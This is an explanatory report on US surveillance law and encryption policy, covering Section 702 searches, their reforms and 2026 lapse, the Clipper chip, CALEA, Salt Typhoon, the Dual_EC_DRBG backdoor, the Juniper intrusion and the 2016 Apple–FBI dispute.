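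When a target writes to someone in Chicago, the agency collects both sides of the conversation. Officials call this incidental collection. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many Americans it affects, and the agencies say they don't know either. Senator Ron Wyden began asking for an estimate in 2011, and in 2017 Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that producing one was not feasible.

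In 2011 the court found a more direct breach when Judge John Bates learned that the NSA's taps on internet cables were also picking up tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, partly because email services bundled several messages together in transit. Bates ruled that the agency's rules for handling them violated the Fourth Amendment, and the agency tightened the rules. In 2017, after further violations, it stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target's address without being to or from the target. Congress removed the power to resume that practice in 2024. In this case a surveillance power clearly shrank, and the court's supervision was a major reason.

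### What "not targeted" left out

On 7 June 2013, two days after The Guardian published the Verizon order, President Obama reassured the public that the internet and email programme Edward Snowden had also exposed "does not apply to U.S. citizens." This was correct about whom the agencies could target, but the FBI could already search its store of Section 702 messages for an American's name or email address and read the results without a warrant. The NSA was barred from such searches until 2011, when the FISA court lifted the ban at the government's request. Americans learned of the change only after Snowden's leaks.

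The government defends these US-person queries by arguing that it collected the messages lawfully and that, as ODNI points out, a query brings in no additional data. It also argues that searches can help the people whose names analysts type in, for example by showing that foreign hackers are trying to break into an American company. Critics reply that the FBI would need a judge's order to get an American's emails from the provider, but can get some of the same emails without one by searching the stored messages.

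Lew Allen had also used the word "incidental" to defend the watch lists of the 1970s. The word is more accurate for Section 702 collection, because the target is a foreigner, but it no longer fits once an analyst searches the collected messages for a particular American.

Courts have disagreed about whether such a search needs a warrant. The FISA court has repeatedly approved the searches without one. In a ruling made public in January 2025, LaShann DeArcy Hall, a federal judge in Brooklyn, held that the government had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching Section 702 data for Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident convicted of trying to support terrorists. She still allowed the evidence because the agents had relied on the law in good faith.

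### The improper searches

The FBI did not need a warrant, but each search had to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or, until 2024, evidence of a crime. In October 2018 Judge James Boasberg of the FISA court described how the bureau had broken this rule. In March 2017, against its lawyers' advice, the FBI had run searches using more than 70,000 identifiers belonging to people with access to its buildings and systems.

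Congress had already set a limit of its own in January 2018, when it required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of some searches in criminal cases unrelated to national security. The FBI never applied for one, although government reviewers found searches that needed it. The requirement depended on FBI staff recognising when it applied, which they failed to do.

The largest disclosure came in May 2023, when the government released a FISA court opinion from the year before. It showed more than 278,000 improper searches, most of them in 2020 and early 2021. FBI staff had searched for crime victims, for suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and for 133 people arrested during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. One analyst had searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign because the analyst thought foreigners might be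 trying to influence it. Justice Department reviewers thought only eight of those search terms had a strong enough foreign connection to justify a search. Another opinion, released that July, described searches in 2022 for a US senator, a state senator, and a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief.

Many of the 278,000 searches came from a few large batches, and staff often misunderstood the rule, so the figure does not show how many Americans agents set out to spy on. The FBI's systems made such mistakes more likely, because for years they included Section 702 data in a search unless the user excluded it. An agent running a routine check could break the rule without noticing. This is much closer to Vaughan's normalisation of deviance than the watch lists were.

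### The FBI's reforms and the 2024 act

Starting in the summer of 2021, the FBI changed its systems and rules. Users had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, write down a reason before reading what a search on an American had found, and get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The bureau also added training and required special approval for searches on sensitive names, such as those of politicians and journalists.

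Congress turned most of these internal rules into law in April 2024 through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. FBI staff now need approval from a supervisor or lawyer before any search on an American. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days, and the FBI must generally tell Congress if a search term identifies one of its members. The act also bans searches made solely to find evidence of a crime, except to meet a legal duty to disclose or preserve evidence or to address a threat of death or serious injury.

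The act did not include a warrant requirement, and an amendment to add one failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. Supporters wanted a judge to decide whether the FBI could read Americans' messages, but the act leaves that decision to the bureau. The internal rules were corrected about four years after the mass search of March 2017, and the statute about seven years after it.

The same act also widened the programme by adding international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence and letting agencies use Section 702 data to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States. In February 2025 the FISA court refused the first certification for drugs because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out the stricter test that applies to information about Americans. It approved a corrected version within seven weeks, in April.

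### Does the fall in searches hold up?

In 2022, the government published the number of FBI searches on Americans for the first time. It reported up to 3.4 million for 2021, about 1.9 million of which related to a single investigation of foreign hackers targeting US infrastructure. The next year, the FBI began counting each search term once, however often staff used it. Counted this way, the 2021 total was just under three million.

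| Year to November | FBI search terms for Americans | Targets of Section 702 (calendar year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 232,432 |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 246,073 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 268,590 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 291,824 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 349,823 |

The new method explains little of the drop, since the table uses it throughout. Even without the hacking investigation, the total would have fallen by about 90% between 2021 and 2022, as the FBI's new rules took hold. ODNI credits technical controls, policy and staff caution for the low numbers since. It calls the rise from 5,518 to 7,413 slight, but it was 34%.

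The count can be too high or too low. A person with five email addresses can account for five search terms, and if one name in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50. Staff ran 3,486 batch queries in 2025, so the overcount could be large. But a term that agents use a hundred times counts once. The FBI also holds messages for only about 3% of Section 702 targets, those relevant to its own full national security investigations. Other agencies hold far more, and their count rose instead of falling. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 3,755 search terms for Americans in 2023 and 7,724 in 2025.

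A bigger problem is that the FBI's count left out some searches. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on a "filter" in an FBI system, which let staff who had called up a set of Section 702 messages narrow it to those involving a particular person. Filtering for an American gave much the same result as searching for that American's name. The FBI had not treated filtering as a query, so staff did not have to record a reason or get approval, and the searches did not appear in the statistics. In March 2026 the FISA court reportedly ruled that the FBI must count them.

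The inspector general also found that the widespread improper searching of earlier years had stopped. A defender of the law such as Glenn Gerstell, who was the NSA's general counsel from 2015 to 2020 and has opposed a warrant requirement, can take the episode as evidence that oversight works, because the government's own reviewers found the gap and the court closed it. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, has argued for years that the FBI keeps breaking rules it promised to follow and that only a judge's approval will protect Americans. The filter fits her argument well, because the FBI decided what counted as a search.

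Both can be partly right, because the numbers before and after 2022 are not equally reliable. Nobody has published a total for the filter, but it would have to be very large to offset a fall of more than two million. The later drop, from 57,094 to 5,518, is far less certain, because once every recorded search required a written reason and a supervisor's approval, staff had an incentive to use a tool that required neither. Whether they did so on a large scale is unknown.

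### A wider definition and an assurance that lapsed

The 2024 act also changed which companies the government can compel. Section 702 had covered phone companies, internet providers and firms that store or process people's messages. In 2022 the FISA court ruled that one company, reportedly a data-centre operator, fell outside this definition, and an appeals panel agreed. Congress responded by adding "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that carries or stores communications. It exempted a few categories, including homes, hotels and restaurants.

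The wording covers much more than data centres. Wyden warned that it could include an office landlord, or a firm whose staff had access to a customer's router. In April 2024 the Biden administration's Justice Department responded with a letter assuring senators that it would use the new power only for the type of company in the court case, and would report to Congress on its use. Mark Warner, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, acknowledged that the drafting was too broad and promised to fix it. The committee put a narrower definition in its next annual bill, but Congress dropped that definition from the final version in December 2024.

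A month later Donald Trump took office. Critics say the new administration has given no similar assurance, and the Justice Department's letter did not bind it. Like the telegraph companies after 1947, the senators who voted for the 2024 act had accepted an official's word instead of a limit in the law. That assurance protected people for about nine months. No public evidence shows that either administration has used the definition beyond the kind of company in the case, but the directives are secret, so the lack of evidence is only weak reassurance.

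### The oversight board loses its members

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed Section 702 in September 2023. All its members thought the programme valuable, a much better verdict than the board had given on the phone records programme in 2014. The board also recommended, by three votes to two, that the FISA court approve each US-person query.

On 27 January 2025 the White House removed the three members who had formed that majority, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc. This left only the Republican Beth Williams on a board that needs three members for a quorum. Felten and LeBlanc sued. In May Judge Reggie Walton, who had rebuked the NSA over its alert list in 2009, ruled their dismissals unlawful, but an appeals court blocked the ruling.

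The board still did some work without a quorum, but it could not start new investigations or vote on recommendations. In September 2025 it released a review of the privacy safeguards for foreigners that President Biden had ordered in 2022, and found that the agencies had updated their rules as required. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the FBI was closing its Office of Internal Auditing, which it had created in 2020 to prevent surveillance abuses, and moving the work to another division. The Justice Department audits under the 2024 act remained, but they are also internal to the executive branch.

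### The votes of 2026

Section 702 has always had an expiry date. Congress renewed the law in 2012, 2018, 2023 and 2024, usually close to the deadline. The 2024 act set the next deadline for April 2026, and Congress then moved it to 12 June.

Some members of both parties opposed renewal because they wanted a warrant requirement. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official and loyalist, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Democratic support collapsed (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). A bipartisan Senate plan fell apart, and seven Republicans, including Rand Paul, Mike Lee and Josh Hawley, voted against an extension, Knox (2026) reported on 5 June in *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up*.

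On 11 June the House failed to pass a short extension before leaving for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The law expired the next day. DiMolfetta (2026), in *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday*, blamed a months-long standoff over privacy and the future of the intelligence office. Three other FISA powers had similarly lapsed in 2020, partly because of a quarrel over Trump's former campaign adviser. In both years the sunset clause gave opponents of surveillance a chance to end the powers, but they needed an unrelated dispute to succeed.

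### Why the collection continues

The agencies have continued to use Section 702 since it expired, because the 2008 act contains transition rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any order or directive in force when the law ends "shall continue in effect until" its own expiry date. The FISA court approved a new one-year certification in March 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that the government can go on collecting under it until 17 March 2027, nine months after the repeal.

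Companies have little room to refuse in the meantime. The court can still enforce directives, and companies that comply are still legally protected. In 2008, a temporary predecessor of Section 702 expired while Yahoo was resisting a directive. The court decided that it could still compel the company, and did so.

The rules governing this last year of collection are partly secret. In April 2026 Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Warner, now its senior Democrat, asked the government to publish the March order within 15 days. The government had not done so by early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community site anoni.net. So Congress has been debating whether to restore the law while the public cannot read the ruling on the uncounted searches.

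After March 2027 the government would generally need individual FISA orders for surveillance it had carried out under Section 702, and it could not plausibly obtain hundreds of thousands of them. A week before the lapse, Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies find other ways of collecting intelligence on the same targets and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order would again rest the collection on the president's authority, as it did between 2001 and 2007. It would also conflict with FISA's rule that the statute is the exclusive means for electronic surveillance inside the country.

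### The defence bill

The government asked Congress in November to restore the law. In a joint letter, the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director warned that delay put lives at risk at home and among troops abroad. The government has also claimed that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, the president's daily intelligence summary, relies on Section 702 information. That is good evidence that the agencies use the programme heavily, but it does little to settle the dispute over warrants, because a warrant rule would restrict searches for Americans and not the collection on foreigners.

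Democrats had just won both chambers in the midterm elections. According to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach the extension to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrived. Congress had used the defence bill in December 2023 to extend Section 702 for four months. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted a vote before January, and warned that otherwise the next Congress would pass "a very different 702".

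Himes offered that as a reason to hurry, but opponents of the plan saw it as a reason to wait. More than 25 advocacy groups wrote to Congress on 12 November, asking it to keep the extension out of the defence bill, require a court order for searches of Americans' messages, and stop agencies from buying personal data from brokers. Wyden told Sledge that real reform had never felt so close.

The House Armed Services Committee released the final defence bill on 8 December. The 4,110-page bill includes much legislation unrelated to defence, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026), by Marcia Smith. None of the nine divisions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is named for FISA, but an extension could be in the division on intelligence or the one called "Other Matters". The House had not yet voted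 on the bill, and the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a bill to keep the government funded. As of 8 December, Section 702 was still repealed and the agencies were still collecting under it.

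## American encryption policy: the Clipper chip, the wiretap law and a weakened standard

An order under Section 702 makes a company hand over a person's messages, but it achieves little if the company cannot read them. American officials began to worry about unreadable messages in the early 1990s, when businesses and private citizens started buying the kind of encryption that only armies and spies had used before.

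### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device costing more than $1,000 that sat between a telephone's handset and its base and encrypted calls. It gave police no way to decrypt them. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the NSA hurriedly designed a chip that gave police access, and AT&T agreed to switch to it after the government promised to buy a large number of the new devices. AT&T recalled the original model. Matt Blaze was then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs.

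On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the new chip, called Clipper, which relied on key escrow. In ordinary escrow, a neutral party holds something valuable and hands it over when agreed conditions are met. Here the item held was the key to a person's phone calls. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the steps in the process.

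1. The factory gives each chip a serial number and a secret device key, which nobody can change afterwards.
2. The government splits the device key into two parts and stores one at the Commerce Department and the other at the Treasury. Either part alone is useless.
3. When two people start a call, their devices agree on a new 80-bit session key and encrypt the call with it, using a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack.
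4. Each chip also sends a "law enforcement access field". This contains the chip's serial number and a copy of the session key, which the chip has locked with its device key. The chip then encrypts the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips share and that police also have.
5. Police with a wiretap order record the call, open the access field with the family key and read the serial number. They take the number and the order to the two departments.
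6. The departments release the two parts of the device key. Police combine them, unlock the session key and decrypt the call. One device key is enough to hear both sides.

### What the government promised

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) promised that the programme would be voluntary and that the chip would give police no new legal powers. It also promised that two "independent entities" would hold the keys and that only officials with legal authority for a wiretap could get them.

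The promise of independence was the weakest. The two departments were separate from the FBI, but both belonged to the executive branch, so the same president was in charge of the people requesting keys and the people guarding them. The chip did not check for a court order. Because the device key lasted as long as the chip, police who obtained it for a 30-day wiretap could technically decrypt any call they recorded on that device before or after those 30 days. The time limit depended on officials following the rules.

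When the government announced Clipper as voluntary, it did not rule out restricting stronger encryption if Clipper failed. In prepared questions and answers released with the announcement, it called this "a fundamental policy question" for a later review. The government made a firmer promise a year later, in May 1994, when Jo Ann Harris, an assistant attorney general, told a Senate subcommittee that it had "absolutely no intention" of requiring private citizens to use a particular kind of cryptography.

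The FBI had already advised the White House that a voluntary scheme would not work. In February 1993, two months before the announcement, its director, William Sessions (1993), sent the National Security Council a paper by the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department. It concluded that technical solutions "will only work if they are incorporated into all encryption products", and that this required legislation. EPIC (1995), a privacy group that obtained the paper under the Freedom of Information Act, argued that Clipper's designers had always known that escrow would have to become mandatory. The paper is good evidence of what the agencies wanted but weaker evidence that Harris's assurance was false, because agencies often ask for laws that presidents decide not to propose.

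### Blaze's attack

The system would fail if a user could encrypt calls with Skipjack without sending a working access field. To prevent this, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a field that passed a check. It could not check the serial number or the locked session key, since it did not have the other chip's device key. It could test only a 16-bit checksum, a short number that the sending chip calculated from the session key and other data about the call.

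The NSA had given Blaze a sample card with a related chip and had agreed that he could publish what he found. In 1994 he showed that the 16-bit checksum was too short. It has only 65,536 possible values, so a field of random digits has a one in 65,536 chance of passing. A cheat can generate random fields on their own chip until one passes, which takes about 65,536 tries on average. If they send that field, the receiving chip accepts it and the call goes ahead. When police open the field, they find a meaningless serial number and no usable key.

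NIST, the agency that issues federal technical standards, set out the government's defence in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It pointed out that the attack did not help anyone eavesdrop on Clipper users, and that a 28-minute delay, a figure from Blaze's own paper, made it impractical for phone calls. It added that the designers had known a determined user could defeat the access feature. Both points are fair, but the second is a significant concession, because a criminal who prepared in advance could keep the strong cipher and remove the police's access. NIST also thought such people would use a different product, which was the critics' main argument against Clipper.

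NIST's technical fact sheet, which the network engineer Paul Ferguson (1994) reposted under the title *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, explains why the checksum was so short. Engineers in industry had wanted no checksum, because an error on a noisy line could then block a call. They accepted one on condition that the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The locked session key took up 80 of these and the serial number 32, which left 16 for the checksum. The designers first planned a 25-bit serial number but lengthened it to accommodate several manufacturers. If they had given those seven bits to the checksum, the attack would have taken 128 times as long, about 60 hours instead of 28 minutes. With a 32-bit checksum, it would have taken about three and a half years.

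### Why the plan failed

Blaze's paper reached the front page of The New York Times, but he thinks Clipper would have failed anyway. Software could already encrypt data at almost no cost, while Clipper needed a special chip. A database of everyone's keys would attract thieves. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could listen to. Discourse Magazine's *Sinking the Clipper Chip* (2025) describes how Apple, IBM and Microsoft joined civil-liberties groups in an unusual alliance against the plan, and how more than 50,000 people signed a petition. By early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its encrypting phones, and some of those models did not contain the chip.

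The government kept trying under other names. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how it replaced government departments with private "trusted third parties" as key holders, and in 1996 renamed the idea "key recovery". It relied on export rules, which treated strong encryption much like weapons, and never limited what Americans could use at home. But most companies did not want to make one product for Americans and a weaker one for everybody else, so the export limits also affected what they sold at home. For years the usual limit was a 40-bit key, and in January 1997 someone broke one in three and a half hours. From the end of 1996 a company could export 56-bit encryption without key recovery, but only if it was developing a key recovery system, and it had to renew its licence every six months.

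In September 1997 FBI director Louis Freeh asked the Senate for a law that would make manufacturers build key recovery into products sold in the United States. Vice President Al Gore said Freeh was speaking for the FBI and that policy had not changed. Congress passed no such law. By then a survey had counted 656 foreign encryption products in 29 countries, so American companies could argue that export limits only cost them sales. The government announced in September 1999 that it would drop most of those limits, and it issued new rules in January 2000.

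The promise that Clipper would be voluntary held in the narrow sense that no law ever required anyone to use it, despite the FBI's advice and seven years of pressure through export rules. Much of the credit goes to companies with money at stake, an advantage that the people on the NSA's watch lists never had.

The export limits also did lasting damage. Engineers had built weak "export-grade" options into internet standards so that products could pass review, and many systems still supported those options long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers and websites into using them. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, also links the practice to flaws found in 2023 in a radio standard used by emergency services. Vermeer thinks the controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption,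 though determined users could still get it.

### CALEA and the exemption for the internet

While Clipper was failing, the FBI won a wiretap law. Police had once tapped a call by finding the right pair of copper wires, but this became harder on digital and mobile networks. *Wiretapping and the Digital Telephony Bill* quotes Freeh telling a House committee that new technology was "impeding or preventing" court-authorised surveillance. In October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires phone companies to ensure their networks can pick out one customer's calls and deliver them to the government.

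Congress included several limits in the wiretap law, according to the bill text in the House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994). An employee of the phone company has to act before a tap inside its switching premises can start. The government may not dictate the design of a service or forbid a new feature. A company does not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the key. The law does not cover "information services", which include electronic messaging.

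In November 1995 The New York Times reported that the FBI wanted a system that would vastly increase wiretapping. Freeh (1995) replied in a letter to the House Judiciary Committee that the 1994 wiretap law "neither expands authority nor ability, it merely maintains the status quo". He was correct about legal authority, because the power to wiretap comes from other statutes. His claim about ability is more doubtful, because the law required companies to design access into their networks, whereas police had previously taken whatever access a network happened to offer.

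Freeh also predicted that the number of wiretaps, 1,154 court orders in 1994, would not rise significantly once companies had fully implemented the law. He was wrong. Blaze reports 3,194 for 2010, almost three times as many. CALEA cannot be the only reason, since mobile phones spread over the same years and judges approved each order.

### The extension to broadband

In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks, to apply CALEA to internet access and internet phone calls. CALEA exempted information services, but it also let the FCC add any transmission service that had become a "replacement for a substantial portion" of local telephone service, if this was in the public interest. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services*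 (2005) notes that the commission had never relied on this clause before.

The FCC reasoned that broadband had replaced dial-up internet access and that internet calling had replaced ordinary phone calls. Both services carried signals and also provided information services, and the commission decided that CALEA covered the carrying part. Universities and others sued, pointing out that in 2002 the same commission had classed cable broadband as purely an information service under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which defines that term in almost the same words as CALEA.

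On 9 June 2006, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the FCC by two votes to one in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), relying on differences between CALEA and the 1996 act. CALEA exempts companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, so a company can be partly covered, while the 1996 act excludes such services completely. CALEA is also a law-enforcement statute, while the 1996 act is deregulatory. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so the judges did not have to decide which reading was best. The dissenting judge, Harry Edwards, wrote that the FCC "apparently forgot to read the words of the statute". Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, called the ruling contrary to what Congress had intended, according to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*.

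The law took eleven years to spread from telephones to broadband. This was function creep in the ordinary sense, but it hardly fits Koops's definition, which requires the change to be imperceptible. The FCC asked for comments, received thousands of pages of them and defended its decision in court. Email, messaging apps and private networks remained exempt. In 2024 the Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* but left in place the rulings that had relied on it, so the extension survives. The FCC would find it harder to win a similar case today.

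### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American phone companies and might have reached the systems the companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon.

The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed part of this on 13 November. The hackers had stolen customers' call records in bulk and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied some information subject to American law-enforcement requests under court orders. By the end of December the White House counted nine American companies among the victims. In August 2025 the FBI said the group had targeted at least 200 American organisations and had been active in 80 countries.

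The US government has not said publicly that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems or used them to listen to calls. Its technical advisory of August 2025 describes hackers entering through known flaws in routers and other network equipment that companies had failed to fix. Many critics of exceptional access nevertheless treat the episode as proof that a wiretap system built for police let in spies. Discourse Magazine, for example, writes that the hackers "exploited backdoors in the telecommunications infrastructure". The breach the government has confirmed is still serious, because a list of wiretap targets could tell China which of its agents the FBI was watching.

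A clearer example comes from Greece, where intruders in 2004 and 2005 secretly switched on the wiretap function in Vodafone Greece's equipment and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. The company had not bought that feature, but the software was already in its switches.

In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that had begun examining the Salt Typhoon attack. This ended the most independent part of the American investigation. Earlier that month, just before the change of administration, the FCC had ruled that CALEA requires phone companies to protect their networks against unlawful interception. In November 2025 the commission, now under a Republican majority, withdrew the ruling by two votes to one. It argued that the ruling was based on a misreading of the law and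 said the companies had voluntarily agreed to strengthen their security.

### A standard with a possible hidden key

The Clipper chip's backdoor was public, but the NSA may later have put a secret one into a public standard. In the lecture *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, Whittaker (2024), president of the Signal messaging service, notes that the agency began a programme codenamed BULLRUN in 2000, just after the export limits fell. Under BULLRUN, the NSA worked with companies to gain access to data and used other means to undermine encryption. Whittaker suspects that officials gave up their public fight because they expected to get what they needed this way, but admits to having no hard proof.

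Encryption keys are made from random numbers, and an attacker who can predict those numbers can defeat even a strong cipher. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. The NSA had written and promoted one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG.

The method uses points on an elliptic curve, a curve on which two points can be added to give a third. Multiplying a point by a number *n* means adding *n* copies of it together. A computer does this quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to find *n* from the result when the curve is large enough. The standard fixes two public points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, and each round has two steps.

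1. It calculates *s*Q and takes the horizontal coordinate of that point, a 256-bit number. It discards 16 bits and outputs the other 240.
2. It calculates *s*P, and the horizontal coordinate of that point becomes the new secret *s* for the next round.

Now suppose that someone knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. They see one 240-bit output and want the next secret.

1. They try all 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits. About half of these correspond to a point on the curve, and one of them is the real *s*Q.
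2. They multiply each candidate by *d*. For the real one this gives *d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P.
3. The horizontal coordinate of *s*P is the generator's next secret. They use it to predict the next output, and compare the prediction with what the generator really produces. Wrong candidates fail, and the right one reveals every later output.

The trick is easier to see with ordinary numbers. Let Q be 5 and *d* be 7, so P is 35. If the secret *s* is 12, then *s*Q is 60, and multiplying that by *d* gives 420, which is also *s*P (12 × 35). Here anyone could find *d* by dividing 35 by 5. On the curve nobody can do that division, but whoever chose the points could have started with *d* and so would know it. The 16 discarded bits give no more protection than Clipper's 16-bit checksum did.

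In August 2007 two Microsoft employees, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained this at a cryptography conference. They had tested it with points of their own and needed only about 32 bytes of output. They did not accuse anyone, because they could not know whether anybody had a *d* for the official points. But the standard did not explain where Q came from. It gave users a safe way to generate their own points, but a product had to use the official ones to get government certification. The generator was also roughly a thousand times slower than the alternatives, so there was little reason to choose it.

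NIST did not act on the warning for six years. In September 2013 The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica reported, from documents Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and the Times identified this one. Within days NIST advised against using it, and in 2015, nine years after publishing it, formally removed it. Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency has *d*. But the documents, the unexplained point and the agency's persistence make a deliberate weakness by far the most likely explanation.

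In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a secret contract to make this generator the default in a toolkit that other companies used in their products. RSA had adopted it in 2004, before NIST approved it, and the NSA then cited that use as a reason to approve it. RSA denied ever entering into a contract intending to weaken its products. This denial could be true even if RSA took the payment, and RSA may have trusted the NSA's advice.

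### The Juniper intrusion

Juniper Networks, an American company, made firewalls that businesses and governments used. From 2008 the firewalls' software, ScreenOS, used Dual_EC with a different Q that Juniper had supplied. Juniper said this was safe because the software passed the output through a second generator before using it, but academic researchers later found that a programming error skipped the second generator. In the same version, Juniper had lengthened from 20 bytes to 32 a random value that the firewall sends openly at the start of each encrypted connection, and 32 bytes is just about enough for the attack.

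In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced Juniper's Q with another. Anyone who knew the *d* for the new point could record encrypted traffic from the firewalls and read it. Juniper discovered the change in December 2015. It first restored its old Q and later removed the generator. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that Juniper had included Dual_EC because the US Defense Department wanted it, and that the company's investigators had linked the intruders to China.

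The Juniper case is probably the best evidence for the claim in Keys Under Doormats that criminals or foreign spies can take over a way in built for one government. The software already contained a mechanism that gave access to whoever chose one number, so the intruder only had to change that number and did not need to steal anyone's *d*.

### Apple and the FBI, 2016

In September 2014 Apple began to encrypt iPhones so that it could no longer unlock them for police. On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone but did not have its passcode. The phone enforced growing delays between wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten.

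On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove these protections. A computer could then try a passcode about every 80 milliseconds, and all 10,000 four-digit codes in under 14 minutes. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders that help carry out their other decisions.

James Comey, the FBI director, wrote that the case was not about setting a precedent and that the bureau only wanted a chance to guess one terrorist's passcode. This was technically accurate. Apple could have tied the software to that phone's identity number, and nobody could have altered it to run on other phones, because they accept only software that Apple has signed. Legally, the claim was much weaker. Apple told a court in Brooklyn that month that the government was asking for help with phones in several other cases, and The New York Times counted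 at least nine. Manhattan's district attorney said he had 175 more phones that he could not open. On 1 March, Comey told a House committee that the bureau would of course use the same legal argument again if courts accepted it.

In the Brooklyn case, Judge James Orenstein had ruled against the government the day before. CALEA mattered to the ruling because Congress had considered in 1994 which companies had to help with surveillance and had left out firms like Apple. Orenstein would not use a general law from 1789 to impose a duty that Congress had chosen not to create.

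No higher court decided the question. On 21 March, a day before the California hearing, the government said that an outside party might be able to open the phone, and a week later it dropped the case because the outside party's method had worked. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that FBI officials had not misled Congress when they said the bureau could not open the phone, but that the bureau had gone to court before asking all its own technical experts for help. One FBI unit had been in contact with a company already close to a solution.

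### The case for access and the reply

American law lets police search almost any place, including a bedroom or a safe, if a judge finds good reason to issue a warrant. Supporters of exceptional access object that encryption only the user can undo puts data beyond the reach of any warrant, and that a company made this decision without asking voters. They point to the people this harms, such as the families of murder victims whose phones stay locked. They also note that Apple already guards a signing key that could do enormous harm if stolen, and ask why it could not guard an access key equally well.

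Keys Under Doormats objects in general to the risks of storing keys and adding complexity, and a reply to the question about the signing key follows from those objections. A company uses its signing key rarely and under its own control, but it would have to use an access key every day, for thousands of police forces whose requests it could not easily verify. Each extra use is another chance for theft or fraud. The paper also raises the problem of other countries. If Apple can open phones for the FBI, the governments of China and Russia can demand the same as a condition of selling phones there, and a promise by American officials to get a warrant would not bind those governments.

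These objections are strongest against access to live messages, where a thief with the key could read millions of people's messages from a distance. They are weaker for a phone that police have already seized, since a thief would need both the key and the phone. In 2019 a working group of former officials and cryptographers convened by the Carnegie Endowment concluded that access to seized phones was the part of the problem most worth discussing, though it did not endorse any design.

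Much therefore depends on how often encryption stops an investigation, and the government's numbers have been poor. Blaze reports that police met encryption in only six of the 3,194 wiretaps of 2010, and that it never kept them from the evidence. That figure predates messaging apps that encrypt by default, and it leaves out wiretaps that police did not request because they expected encryption to defeat them. For phones, the FBI told Congress that it had been unable to open 7,775 devices in 2017. In May 2018 the bureau admitted that it had counted many devices more than once, and The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. That is still many devices, but officials had argued for changing the law using a number several times too large.

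Police have mostly turned to exploiting flaws in the phone or computer where the readable text is, the method that ended the San Bernardino case. Blaze thinks this is better than key escrow because it works against chosen targets rather than everyone. But it gives police and their suppliers a reason to keep quiet about flaws that criminals could also find.

### The American debate in 2026

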